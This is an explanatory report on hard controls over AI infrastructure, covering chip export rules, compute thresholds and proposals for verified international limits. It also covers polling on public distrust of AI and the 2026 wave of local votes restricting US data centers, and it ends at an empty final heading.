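# Public distrust of AI and national demands for hard controls over AI infrastructure

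## What are hard controls over AI infrastructure, and who distrusts whom?

Hard controls over AI infrastructure are binding limits on who may own, build, place, access or run the equipment behind AI. That equipment includes chips, the machines that make them, the servers and data centers that house them, their power supply and the cloud services that rent them out. A hard control is enforced by law, inspection or the hardware itself, which distinguishes it from a promise or a voluntary standard. For example, a requirement that a chipmaker get a license before shipping to China is a hard control, but an AI company's pledge to test its models before release is not.

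The United States put hard controls into practice in October 2022, when it stopped sales of the chips most relevant to AI to Chinese organizations. Others have since asked for very different controls. Some residents want no data center near their town, and some researchers want rival powers to inspect each other's computing sites. Most of these demands involve distrust, but often of different things.

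### From the chipmaking machine to the rented chip

Making an AI chip requires a lithography machine, which uses light to print circuit patterns on silicon. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML builds machines that print with it, Gizmodo reports, citing Bloomberg. TSMC of Taiwan uses these machines to do about 90% of the world's advanced chip fabrication, according to an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI. Most of the designs come from other companies, chiefly Nvidia, which has about 90% of the market for AI processors.

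An AI processor needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside it to supply data fast enough to keep it busy. A manufacturing step called advanced packaging joins the two. The memory has three major suppliers, all effectively sold out, according to Epoch AI. In 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together took more than 90% of the world's supply of both the memory and the packaging, but only about 12% of advanced processor production, because phones and PCs use the same kind of silicon. For anyone trying to count AI chips, an order for packaging is therefore a much better sign of AI chip production than an order for processors.

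Most of the finished chips go to a few American companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own over 70% of the world's AI computing power, with Google alone owning about a quarter. Chinese companies together own just over 5%. That figure excludes smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese firms rent abroad, so it understates what they can use. Epoch doubts, however, that smuggling comes close to closing the gap.

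The companies that use AI chips often don't own them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their computing power from cloud providers. Customers can also rent chips located in another country and use them over a network, which the industry calls remote access. Controls that apply only to where chips are shipped don't cover this use.

Renters use the chips to train AI models and to run them. To train a model, a developer runs an enormous number of calculations over a body of data, on tens of thousands of linked chips, until the numbers inside the model (its weights) produce good predictions. Running the finished model is called inference. One copy needs only a few chips, but popular services run so many copies that inference uses most AI computing power.

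### Why hardware?

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, by Sastry, Heim and colleagues, gave the argument for governing AI through its hardware its present form in February 2024. It set out how computing power, or "compute", differs from everything else that goes into AI. Five of the nineteen authors listed OpenAI as their affiliation. They credit Tim Hwang, who wrote on the subject in 2018, as one of the first to see its importance, but most later proposals start from the 2024 paper.

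A chip can do only so much work at once, and whoever holds it can shut everyone else out, if need be by unplugging it. Sastry and colleagues call this property excludability. They contrast chips with information, such as an algorithm or a trained model, which anyone can copy for almost nothing once someone has posted it. The US government learned this in the 1970s, when it tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm.

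Compute is also detectable. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and the largest sites cover several football fields and need building permits and power contracts. A data center is much harder to hide than software, although a determined government could bury one, and satellite pictures cannot show what the computers inside are doing. A regulator also has few companies to watch in the supply chain, because one makes the key machines and another dominates chip manufacturing.

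The remaining property is that compute is quantifiable. Two units are in use, and they measure different things. A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, and a count of FLOP gives the total amount of calculation that went into something, usually the training of a model. Total processing performance, or TPP, is the US export rules' measure of how powerful a chip is: trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the operation (the number of binary digits in the numbers it handles). The H100 has a rated speed of 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so

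$$\text{TPP} = 990 \times 16 = 15{,}840.$$

At that speed, one H100 would need about 3,200 years to perform $10^{26}$ operations. Under President Biden's Executive Order 14110, companies had to report training runs of that size to the US government until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Real chips fall well short of their rated speed. If they reach 30% of it, as Sastry and colleagues assume in their cost estimate, 100,000 H100s would perform $10^{26}$ operations in about 39 days.

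The paper advocates these controls but is open about their dangers. If cloud companies must report what their customers compute, the reports may expose personal data and trade secrets, and they would be an attractive target for spies. A remote off switch in every chip would attract hackers, and whoever controls the government could also use it. Central control over a resource that the whole economy needs could help powerful companies bend regulators to their interests, or help a state suppress dissent. Sastry and colleagues therefore want controls to cover only industrial-scale AI computing. By their estimate, data center AI chips made up under 1% of high-end chips in 2022 and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips. This limit would protect laptop owners, but it would do much less about concentrated power, because that power comes from industrial-scale machines.

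### What has changed since 2024

Sastry and colleagues expected hardware controls to become less effective as developers learned to do more with less compute. Two years later, Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned of catastrophe from AI, cites estimates in *The Closing Window* (2026) that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. If a model needs $10^{26}$ operations today, an equally able model in three years would need about $4 \times 10^{24}$ at the slow rate, which would still take a large data center. At the fast rate it would need about $5 \times 10^{20}$, which a single H100 could perform in under three weeks. A threshold written into law could therefore last for years or be useless almost at once, depending on a rate that nobody knows to within a factor of ten.

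Sastry and colleagues offer the partial answer that efficiency gains also help the leading companies, so the most capable model at any time should still need a cluster large enough for regulators to find. Control over the largest clusters therefore continues to work when the danger lies in being ahead, as with a rival that has the best military AI. It eventually fails when the danger is a fixed level of ability, such as the ability to design a pathogen, because the computing power needed to reach that level falls every year and will at some point drop below any legal threshold.

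Developers can also improve a model's results after training by letting it reason for longer or try many answers and keep the best. This can use nearly as much computing power as a small training run. *Beyond Training* (2026) concludes that thresholds on training compute are still useful as a first screen but are not enough to support a whole system of rules.

A third development could make large training runs harder to detect. Developers used to need all their chips in one place, because the chips had to exchange data constantly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites research in which large-scale training used about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth between chips, which would let a developer spread one training run over many smaller sites. The paper warns that if this trend continues, regulators could within a decade lose the ability to detect frontier training. It also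 reports the view of Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, that AI compute is "just distributed computing", and that governing it would require control over distributed computing as a whole.

Mueller's objection is strong against any scheme that tries to cover every chip, but weaker, at least for now, against controls on the largest sites. Nobody has shown that scattered training can keep pace with the frontier, and ownership has become more concentrated. By Epoch AI's count, the five big American companies held 63% of the world's AI compute in early 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025. The absolute number of smuggled chips should worry a regulator more. Epoch cites an estimate, with wide uncertainty, that smugglers moved over 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips into China in 2024. That is a small share of the world total, but enough for the 39-day training run above.

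### Four kinds of hard control

A denial control keeps a technology from someone else. It is usually an export control, a law that requires a license before listed goods, software or know-how may go to certain places, users or uses. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs these rules. In November 2026 it moved to close the gap left by remote access. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), an exporter now needs a license to supply a data center anywhere in the world that will give companies from China and certain other countries access to more than 12 million TPP. At 15,840 TPP per H100, that is about 757 H100s, close to the figure of about 750 in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

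Limits on building restrict what anyone may construct on a state's or a town's own land, even when no foreigners are involved. The clearest examples are the temporary bans on new data centers that some American towns and counties have passed.

Countries seek sovereignty controls because they fear depending on foreign infrastructure. Sastry and colleagues list espionage, sabotage, sudden price rises and political interference as risks for a country that relies on data centers abroad or in foreign hands. A sovereignty control keeps the infrastructure in the country's own territory, ownership or jurisdiction, so that no foreign state can spy through it or switch it off. For example, France's national cybersecurity agency approves cloud providers to handle sensitive data under its SecNumCloud standard, which caps non-European ownership and requires the data to stay in the European Union.

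The last kind of control is a verified mutual limit, which rivals accept together and can check on each other. No such limit on AI is in force, but Barnett describes a proposal in which states would ban training runs above a set amount of compute and gather all but small groups of AI chips into monitored data centers. They would track new chips from the factory to those sites, restrict research that makes large clusters unnecessary, and let other countries verify all of these measures. People could keep using existing models. The hardest part is for each side to convince the other that it has no secret stock of chips, including at military bases that it would rather not open. Barnett points to the START treaties, under which Washington and Moscow accepted invasive monitoring of nuclear sites despite their deep distrust of each other.

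These controls can interfere with each other. Barnett wants export controls on chipmaking tools because a concentrated supply chain is easier to monitor under some future agreement. Sastry and colleagues warn that a country cut off from chips has a strong incentive to build its own supply chain, which would give inspectors more factories to monitor and reduce the leverage of the countries imposing the controls. Both effects are plausible, and which is stronger depends largely on how fast the excluded country can catch up.

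### Three kinds of distrust

People who say they distrust AI may mean the systems, which could take their jobs or escape human control, or the companies that build and sell them. This kind of distrust leads most directly to limits on building and to rules for AI companies. Distrust of other states leads to denial and sovereignty controls, because someone can think AI is perfectly safe and still not want China or the United States to have more of it or to control access to it. Distrust of other states also leads to verified mutual limits, but these usually require some fear of the technology as well, since a state that sees no danger in AI has little reason to limit itself.

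Distrust of one's own government complicates the other two kinds of distrust, because the state normally enforces hard controls. People who fear AI companies may want officials to see what runs in every large data center, but people who fear the officials will see the same measure as surveillance, and both groups understand it correctly.

The three also differ on how much to build. A citizen who distrusts AI may want fewer data centers in the country, while one who distrusts China may want more of them, and quickly, so that China does not get ahead. Many people distrust both. The two citizens could support the same export control, one because it might slow AI down and the other because it slows down only China, but disagree when a developer applies to build a data center nearby.

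## How far does the public distrust AI, and what does it want governments to do?

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, and in much of the world people are more often worried than excited about it. Surveys are better evidence of this unease than of support for hard controls, because pollsters usually ask about regulation or a slower pace and seldom about chips, data centers or inspections.

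### Concern about AI

In spring 2025, Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organization, asked people in 25 countries whether the "increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both (*How People Around the World View AI*, 2025). Concern was more common than excitement. Half of Americans were mainly concerned, compared with 16% of South Koreans and 19% of Indians, the lowest figures in Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025).

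Pew surveyed 37 countries about AI in 2026. In the median country, 37% of adults were mainly concerned and 41% were equally concerned and excited, according to IOL's *IA vai roubar empregos?*, a Portuguese news report. Pew had changed the list of countries since its earlier survey, so the two years' medians don't show a trend. In high-income countries, a median of 40% of adults were mainly concerned, compared with 31% in middle-income countries, according to Pew Research Center's *Concerns about AI are especially widespread in high-income countries* (2026). The medians for mainly excited adults were 14% and 13%, respectively.

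The share of Americans mainly concerned about AI was 37% in 2021, 38% in 2022, and 52% in both 2023 and June 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time*. It jumped in the year after ChatGPT came out and has hardly moved since. But Pew Research Center's *What do young people around the world think about AI?* (2026) shows that among Americans aged 18 to 34 the share rose from 40% to 55% between 2024 and 2026, while older groups stayed level or became less concerned. Among Swedes under 35, it rose from 24% to 45% in one year. Concern also grew among young adults in Poland, Brazil, Japan and Australia.

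Gallup, another American polling company, published a seemingly opposite result in September 2026. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that more adults expressed positive feelings about AI than negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries Gallup polled. Both results can be true because so many people have mixed feelings, which can count as positive in one survey and as neither positive nor negative in the other. Gallup's own account, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026), also describes high levels of worry in Western countries.

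Two American polls from 2026 show how much measured support for AI depends on whether a question has a middle option. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters (reported in The Washington Times, 2026), 57% thought the costs of AI outweigh its benefits and 34% thought the reverse, leaving 9% in between. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that 39% thought AI does more harm than good, 9% thought it does more good than harm, and 52% thought it does equal amounts of each. Gallup's 39% was up from 31% a year earlier but about the same as in 2023.

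Americans answer more consistently about speed. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 63% of the 5,119 adults Pew surveyed in February 2026 said AI was moving too quickly, 19% said the pace was about right, 2% said too slowly and 16% weren't sure. The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organization NORC, surveyed 2,140 adults in late September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of them said too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Hardly anyone in that poll was undecided, and the shares for about right (27%) and too slow (8%) were higher than in Pew's. *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (Tech Newsday, 2026) reports that 71% said "too fast" in an Economist/YouGov poll in May. Since three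 pollsters found shares between 63% and 71%, the result probably doesn't depend on the wording.

Meanwhile, the share of Americans who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, although Gottfried and colleagues had changed the question slightly. Adults under 50 are about twice as likely as older adults to use ChatGPT, yet adults under 30 are the age group most likely to expect AI to harm society (48%). People can use AI and still sincerely distrust it, just as they can drive every day and still want speed limits, and some of the 38% of workers who use chatbots on the job may have little choice. But distrust hasn't so far kept people from using a free product, which is a reason to be less confident that it will make them accept higher prices or worse services in return for limits on AI.

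### Trust in governments to regulate it

Axios reported that 55% of people in the 2025 survey trusted their own country to regulate AI. Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* reports that a median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, while 34% did not. The median shares were 37% who trusted the United States and 48% who did not, and 27% who trusted China and 60% who did not.

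In 2025, 44% of Americans trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively and 47% did not. But when Pew asked how much confidence they had in the US government to do so, 62% had little or none in 2024 and 67% in 2026. Because distrust in 2025 was far below the figures for the years before and after, the change in wording from "trust" to "confidence" probably explains most of the difference. The figures support only a rough estimate that between half and two-thirds of Americans distrust their government on AI. Distrust of the companies is similar. Gottfried and colleagues found that 59% had little or no confidence in them to develop and use AI responsibly, the same as in 2024.

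Democrats are now more likely than Republicans to lack confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI, a reversal since 2024. That year, under President Biden, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats lacked confidence. In 2026, under President Trump, 61% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats did. Much of this is distrust of whoever holds office, so a law that gives officials power over data centers could gain and lose supporters with every change of president. In September 2026, according to Labow, 39% thought neither party could do a good job on AI, while 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% the Republicans.

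People who distrust AI also tend to distrust those who would control it. In Greece, for example, 62% of those mainly excited about AI trusted the EU to regulate it, compared with 30% of those mainly concerned. Pew Research Center found a similar pattern in trust in the United States, China and people's own governments to regulate AI. This is awkward for advocates of hard controls, because the people most likely to want limits on AI are also the least likely to trust the authorities that would enforce them.

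Trust in a foreign country to regulate AI mostly follows a person's general opinion of that country. Among Turks, 57% of those who like the United States trust it to regulate AI, compared with 12% of those who dislike it. Few respondents can know much about American AI law, so their answers are better evidence of distrust between nations than of their views on regulation.

### Opinion of China, and opinion inside it

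In 2026 Pew asked 13,696 adults in another 12 countries the same questions about trust. Pew Research Center's *Do people trust China, the U.S. or the EU to regulate AI?* (2026) reports that a median of 43% trusted China to regulate AI, compared with 35% for the United States and 34% for the EU. Because these were different and mostly middle-income countries, where people tend to view China more favorably, the results don't show that China overtook the others within a year. People in Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan, Sri Lanka and the Palestinian territories trusted China most. The Philippines was the only country where people trusted the United States more than both China and the EU.

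Together, the two surveys show that public trust in China to regulate AI varies widely between countries. Only 13% of Americans and 7% of Japanese trusted China to do so in 2025, while Kenyans, Nigerians and South Africans were more likely to trust it than not. If the American government asks Malaysia or Pakistan to keep Chinese equipment out of their data centers, it cannot assume that the public there shares its suspicion of China.

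Pew's 2026 survey does not include mainland China. Censorship affects poll results there in two ways. Respondents who think officials might see their answers have a reason to praise the government. Censorship also changes what people know, so someone who has read little about AI accidents or lost jobs may honestly report little worry. Anonymous questionnaires help only with the first problem. Answers about whether people use AI should be reasonably comparable across countries. But a figure for trust in Beijing's regulation of AI could not be compared with the 44% of Americans who trust Washington's, because Americans risk nothing by criticizing their government.

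### What people ask for

Regulation is the most popular demand. In a May 2026 Fox News poll, 40% of registered voters said it was extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and 37% said it was very urgent (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). AP-NORC asked adults how important various goals should be to the government. About 8 in 10 rated human control of AI extremely or very important, and about as many said the same of protecting workers (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*). About half gave that rating to innovation, and slightly fewer to competition with China.

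Some polls show support for stricter measures. Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports that 73% of American adults favored slow, heavily regulated development and 64% favored an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe. Only 5% wanted development as fast as possible. The institute commissioned the poll and campaigns for limits on such systems. The pause also came with a reassuring condition, proof of safety, so supporting it does not mean supporting a permanent ban. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from September 2026, summarized its own poll as support for slowing AI development but not for stopping it, which seems to describe American opinion better than "prohibition" does.

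People also tend to agree with the statements pollsters give them. An Economist/YouGov poll of 1,604 adult citizens in mid-2026 included both hopeful and critical statements about AI. Weimer (2026) reported in *Americans See AI's Promise. They Just Don't Trust It* that three-quarters of respondents considered AI incapable of ethical decisions, while a majority agreed that it would open up new possibilities and relieve suffering. These views are compatible, but a campaigner on either side could have published only the results that suited them and claimed a public mandate.

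The opinions may also be shallow. A person can rate human control, jobs, growth and the environment all as very important, because the questions don't require choosing among them or weighing AI against other concerns, such as food prices. Many people also know little about AI. Only 4% of adults in Bangladesh have heard or read a lot about it, compared with 53% in Singapore, according to Pew Research Center's *Who has heard or read a lot about AI* (2026). In many countries a fifth or more don't know how AI will affect jobs, and Pew Research Center's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026) says that opinion "may still be taking shape". Americans have thought about AI more than most, and data centers have become an issue in their election campaigns, but a national majority for "regulation" is compatible with almost any law.

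Public support for international rules on AI predates the present alarm. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reviews surveys up to early 2025. In July 2023, after reading arguments for both, 41% of American voters preferred international regulation of AI and 24% preferred national regulation. For military uses such as nuclear weapons, 60% wanted international rules. Gallup, working with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with rivalry in technology, also found a majority for multilateral cooperation. But support for an agreement seems stronger than confidence in one, as 58% of British adults in another survey doubted that countries can work together effectively on AI safety.

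### American leadership under shared control

The survey most relevant to this tension comes from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute that does much of its work for the government. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) questioned 2,000 US adults in March and April 2025 and weighted the answers to match the population. They presented the survey in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* at the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI.

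Respondents first rated, on a ten-point scale, how important it was that someone monitor and oversee the most capable AI systems. A rating of 10 was given by 48%, and 78% gave at least a 6. The question described the overseer as "a responsible entity", which is hard to object to. American leadership in AI also mattered to most respondents, with 37% rating it 10 and 72% at least 6. Concern about Chinese leadership was almost the same, at 38% and 72%. The two ratings had a correlation of 0.56, so many, but not all, of the people who cared about one also cared about the other.

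The main question was who respondents would "trust most to manage and operate" AI as it becomes more capable. The choices were the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight, or none of the above. "None of the above" was the most common answer. More than half of those who chose another answer picked one of the two partnerships.

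Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as having no opinion, which was surely true of some respondents. But the question asked whom people trust, so someone who trusts nobody would also give that answer. Many Americans trust neither party with AI, so this second reading deserves at least equal weight, and it makes the result much less encouraging for any institution that hopes to take charge.

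The researchers then estimated how each rating was related to the choice of operator, holding the other ratings, age, income and sex constant. They used a multinomial logit model, which estimates the odds of choosing each answer over a reference answer, here "none of the above". If a rating has a coefficient of $\beta$, each extra point on the ten-point scale multiplies those odds by $e^{\beta}$. The rating for importance of monitoring has a coefficient of $0.208$ for the multinational partnership. Since $e^{0.208} \approx 1.23$, each extra point is associated with 23% higher odds of choosing the partnership over "none of the above". The table converts the other coefficients in the same way.

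| Preferred operator | Per point of importance of monitoring | Per point of importance of US leadership | Per point of concern about Chinese leadership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multinational partnership | +23% | +18% | no clear effect |
| Public-private partnership | no clear effect | +28% | no clear effect |
| US government | +12% | +26% | +14% |
| Private firms | −9% | +19% | +11% |

People can thus want both American leadership and shared control. Those who cared more about US leadership were more likely to name *any* of these operators, including the multinational one. By contrast, someone who rated their fear of China 10 rather than 5 had almost twice the odds of choosing the US government over "none of the above", but no greater odds of choosing a multinational partnership. Sargent and colleagues conclude that tension with China may have to ease before Americans accept control by institutions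 outside the United States.

Men chose both kinds of partnership more often than women did, and people in households with incomes above $50,000 chose them more often than people in the poorest households. The income difference matters a little politically because the idea appeals most to people who are better off.

This evidence does not show public support for a treaty with China. The question was about who should run advanced AI, and a multinational partnership to run it is closer to a shared laboratory than to a treaty in which rivals verify each other's limits. The question also did not specify the partnership's members. A respondent could have had in mind the United States and its allies working together to stay ahead of China, which would be compatible with export controls against Chinese companies.

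### When the question mentions China

Americans care less about winning the AI race than their politicians often suggest when they argue that the country can't slow down because China won't. In June 2026, 43% of Americans thought it extremely or very important that the United States lead the world in AI, according to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026). The share was 56% among those 65 and older but only 26% among those under 30. In all, 36% thought that China was ahead, 12% thought that the United States was, and a third weren't sure. Even so, most Americans have not so far wanted AI to develop faster.

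A Fox News poll in December 2025 asked voters to choose between careful AI development to manage risks and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that about 8 in 10 chose careful development and 2 in 10 chose rapid development. A forced choice avoids the bias from people who tend to agree with any statement, though the word "careful" may have made that option more attractive. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling effort, found that a plurality agreed that Chinese Communist Party leadership in AI would endanger Americans more than rapid AI development at home. It concluded that the threat of China can soften support for restrictions, but that rapid development was still a minority position.

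To measure how mentioning China affects support for caution on AI, a pollster would have to split a sample at random and mention China to only one half. Fox gave everyone the same choice, so its poll shows that caution can win when the question mentions China, but not how much the mention reduced support for it. The same method could test the effect of verification. The pollster would ask half the sample about a limit on AI that binds both the United States and China, and the other half about the same limit with inspectors in Chinese and American data centers. If many people share the British doubt that countries can work together, inspections might raise support considerably. They might also lower it, because they would let Chinese inspectors into American facilities. Neither the Fox question nor RAND's mentioned verification.

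## When does public distrust lead to limits on building?

Distrust leads to limits on building when enough voters care about the issue, someone has the power to block a physical project, and a politician gains by blocking it. American data centers met all three conditions in 2026, while AI models meet only the first. On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers and chose new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026).

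### Why data centers rather than models

Opposition to data centers grew quickly. Registered voters were evenly split in August 2025 on having one built near them, but by May 2026 only 21% supported it and 71% opposed it, according to two polls by the climate news outlet Heatmap (cited in Masley 2026, *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*). University of Pennsylvania surveys show a smaller rise in opposition, from 49% in early 2026 to 61% in August (cited in Walker 2026, *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage*). In a Gallup poll from March, 71% of Americans opposed a data center in their area, while 53% opposed a nuclear power plant (cited in Roth 2026, *Will reports of foreign influence campaigns be used to discredit valid criticisms*).

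People can also see and hear a data center. The newsletter Gradient Flow describes a complex in Port Washington, Wisconsin, that takes one minute and 42 seconds to drive past at 70 miles per hour, or about two miles. The neighbors live with the hum, the construction and any strain on the grid, while the benefits go to users and companies elsewhere.

A data center developer may need rezoned land, an environmental permit, a grid connection and a tax exemption, and officials can refuse any of these. A town can't block a chatbot this way, because its residents can use one that runs in another state. Local power over data centers is also limited. Gradient Flow describes a small township that voted 4 to 1 against rezoning land for a data center but settled when the much richer developer sued.

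Politicians lose little by rejecting data centers. The main defenders of these projects are utilities, developers and AI companies, which few people trust, whereas a car factory has workers and suppliers to defend it. Gallup also found opposition in both parties, among 75% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans.

All three conditions were present in Utah in 2026. Officials in Box Elder County approved Stratos, a 40,000-acre data center project led by the Canadian investor and television personality Kevin O'Leary, and hundreds of people protested. After the state Senate president raised concerns, O'Leary agreed to shrink the project to a quarter of its size, according to KERA News' *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026).

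### From tax breaks to moratoria

In 2025, local opposition blocked or delayed dozens of American data center projects worth more than $150 billion, according to the research firm Data Center Watch, cited in Folha de Pernambuco's *OpenAI acusa chineses de usarem ChatGPT para alimentar resistências a data centers*. That figure includes delayed projects that may still go ahead. That November, Georgia's voters removed two Republicans from the commission that regulates the state's utilities. One of the Democrats who replaced them had accused the commission of "rubber-stamping" rate increases, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Voters’ Anger at High Electricity Bills and Data Centers* (2025).

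State governments then began to withdraw their support. Ohio's Republican governor suspended a tax exemption for data center developers in May 2026, and the Democratic governor of Illinois paused his state's incentives in July, according to Infobae's *Cuatro gobernadores electos de Estados Unidos quieren frenar los centros de datos* (2026). In June, New York's legislature was close to passing a one-year moratorium on some data centers, according to E&E News' *Republicans probe China’s influence in data center opposition*.

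Texas changed course most abruptly. Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, had wanted the state to be the "epicenter of AI development". In August 2026, while campaigning for re-election, he paused new data center connections to the power grid until the grid operator had audited the projects awaiting approval. In September he ordered environmental regulators to stop issuing permits until the audit was complete, according to Scripps News' *Voters elected governors to curb data centers* (2026). The orders did not apply to data centers that were already running. The Daily Upside's *The Lone Star State of Data Centers After Historic Texas Midterms* reports that they still put almost a fifth of all planned American data center capacity at risk of delay.

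After the pause was announced, the advocacy group Public Citizen found that the state was still issuing some permits, and officials then shut down the automatic system responsible, as Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. Abbott's Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, dismissed the pause as an election stunt, promised a real moratorium, and won by 57% to 41%.

### What the midterms decided

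The local measures are the clearest evidence from the midterms, because voters were deciding only about data centers. Counts vary, but *Election results 2026* (Chen, 2026) gives a tally for the whole year by the election website Ballotpedia, in which 46 of 47 decided measures favored more limits. The one exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people. More than half of the November measures began as citizen initiatives, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026).

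The electorate was small, however. In *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson*, Slade, Stockton and colleagues count 265,967 votes, 77% of them for restrictions. About half of the contests were in Ohio. Voters in places that put data centers on the ballot had probably thought about them more than most Americans had, although an NBC News exit poll found that nearly the same share, 76%, opposed a new data center in their own community.

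Some of these measures paused approvals for a period such as 180 days, and others required a public vote before construction or only advised officials. Most were not permanent bans. A much stricter Kansas measure imposed a ten-year ban on data centers that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026). Projects with final approval often keep it, because many states protect rights that a developer has already acquired.

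The most common measure, particularly in the Midwest, was a cap on a site's electricity demand, typically 25 megawatts. Running 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips takes more than that, so a town that adopts such a cap to protect its power supply also excludes the largest AI training clusters, whether or not it intends to.

In the races for governor, most of the winners who had made data centers an issue wanted some kind of pause.

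| State | Winner | Position on new data centers |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | Gina Hinojosa (Democrat) | Moratorium until the Legislature passes protections for power and water |
| Ohio | Amy Acton (Democrat) | Moratorium unless companies pay their full energy costs, supply their own generation and meet environmental rules |
| Georgia | Keisha Lance Bottoms (Democrat) | One-year ban on construction |
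| Wisconsin | David Crowley (Democrat) | Pause until the state completes an environmental review |
| Florida | Byron Donalds (Republican) | No moratorium; each locality decides |

It is hard to say how many votes the data center issue changed in these races. In the NBC exit poll, 23% called data centers crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor. But people readily agree that an issue mattered when a pollster names it. In another poll, about 4 in 10 voters said the economy was the most important issue. Doan, Ford and Eckhouse, in *AI data centre boom is set for upheaval after US midterm election*, attribute the Democrats' capture of both houses of Congress to the cost of living and the war in Iran. A pre-election poll in Wisconsin found strong opposition to data centers, but the issue ranked below the cost of living, immigration and the economy, according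 to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. Democrats would probably have done well without the issue. Politicians may still conclude that opposing data centers helps, and that belief could affect policy whether or not it is true.

Their promises may also change less than the word "moratorium" suggests. Gordon Johnson, an analyst whom Doan and colleagues quote, estimates that Hinojosa's victory immediately puts about 13 gigawatts of planned capacity in Texas at risk. He expects projects with power, permits and steel to continue, and those with power but no state environmental permit to be delayed by 12 to 18 months. Those with neither would probably go to Louisiana, Oklahoma "or nowhere". Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies think higher costs are more likely than a large reduction in Texas construction.

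A national moratorium is further away. Senator Bernie Sanders has called for one. Slade and colleagues, who write for an advocacy outlet, count at least 47 winning congressional candidates who ran on the idea, which is less than a tenth of Congress. President Trump, who could veto it, has said communities that reject data centers will end up "backwards and poor", according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026).

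### Power bills, water, noise, jobs and fear of AI

Campaigns focused on electricity. Researchers at Ohio Northern University found that worry about home power bills and the grid was equally strong in cities, suburbs and farming communities. Data centers are raising bills, but so is utilities' spending to modernize the grid and protect it against extreme weather.

Gallup's poll found other motives as well, with 72% of respondents citing environmental or quality-of-life concerns, according to Slade and colleagues. Water is the most memorable of these, but many newer data centers recycle their cooling water, and some use less than nearby golf courses, according to Gradient Flow. Noise matters mainly to close neighbors.

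One complaint about data centers is that they create few jobs. *Learnings from Five Cases of Data Center Development and Defiance* (Barakat, 2025) reports that developers promised more than 400 jobs in Zeewolde in the Netherlands and 100 in Querétaro in Mexico, while a data center employs at most 20 people on site. Construction work and taxes are stronger arguments for data centers. Gradient Flow estimates that a project may provide about 500 well-paid construction jobs for two to six years. It also reports that Microsoft was due to pay Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, about $19.6 million in property tax in 2026, or roughly $700 per resident.

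The other complaint is that AI will take people's jobs wherever it runs. None of these polls separates this fear from the local grievances. Opposition is also high among people with no project nearby. Noise from a project cannot explain their opposition, but power bills could, because a utility can spread its costs over a whole region.

The motives matter because money could satisfy some of them. ChinaTalk's *Blaming China for Datacenter NIMBYism Is Cope* considers a data center proposed for DeForest, Wisconsin, a village of about 11,500 people. Paying every resident $10,000 a year would cost 3.8% of the data center's annual revenue, and the article argues that the village would probably have approved the project on those terms. Gradient Flow is more doubtful because a larger payment can look like an attempt to buy residents' consent when they already distrust the company. Developers have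 added to the distrust by having local officials sign nondisclosure agreements that prevented them from naming the company or disclosing the expected power demand.

Acton's conditional moratorium in Ohio would be a useful test of why residents object. If they drop their objections once companies pay all their own energy costs, power bills were the main problem. If residents still object, distrust of AI or its makers probably matters more than the campaign slogans suggest.

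### Would limits at home help China?

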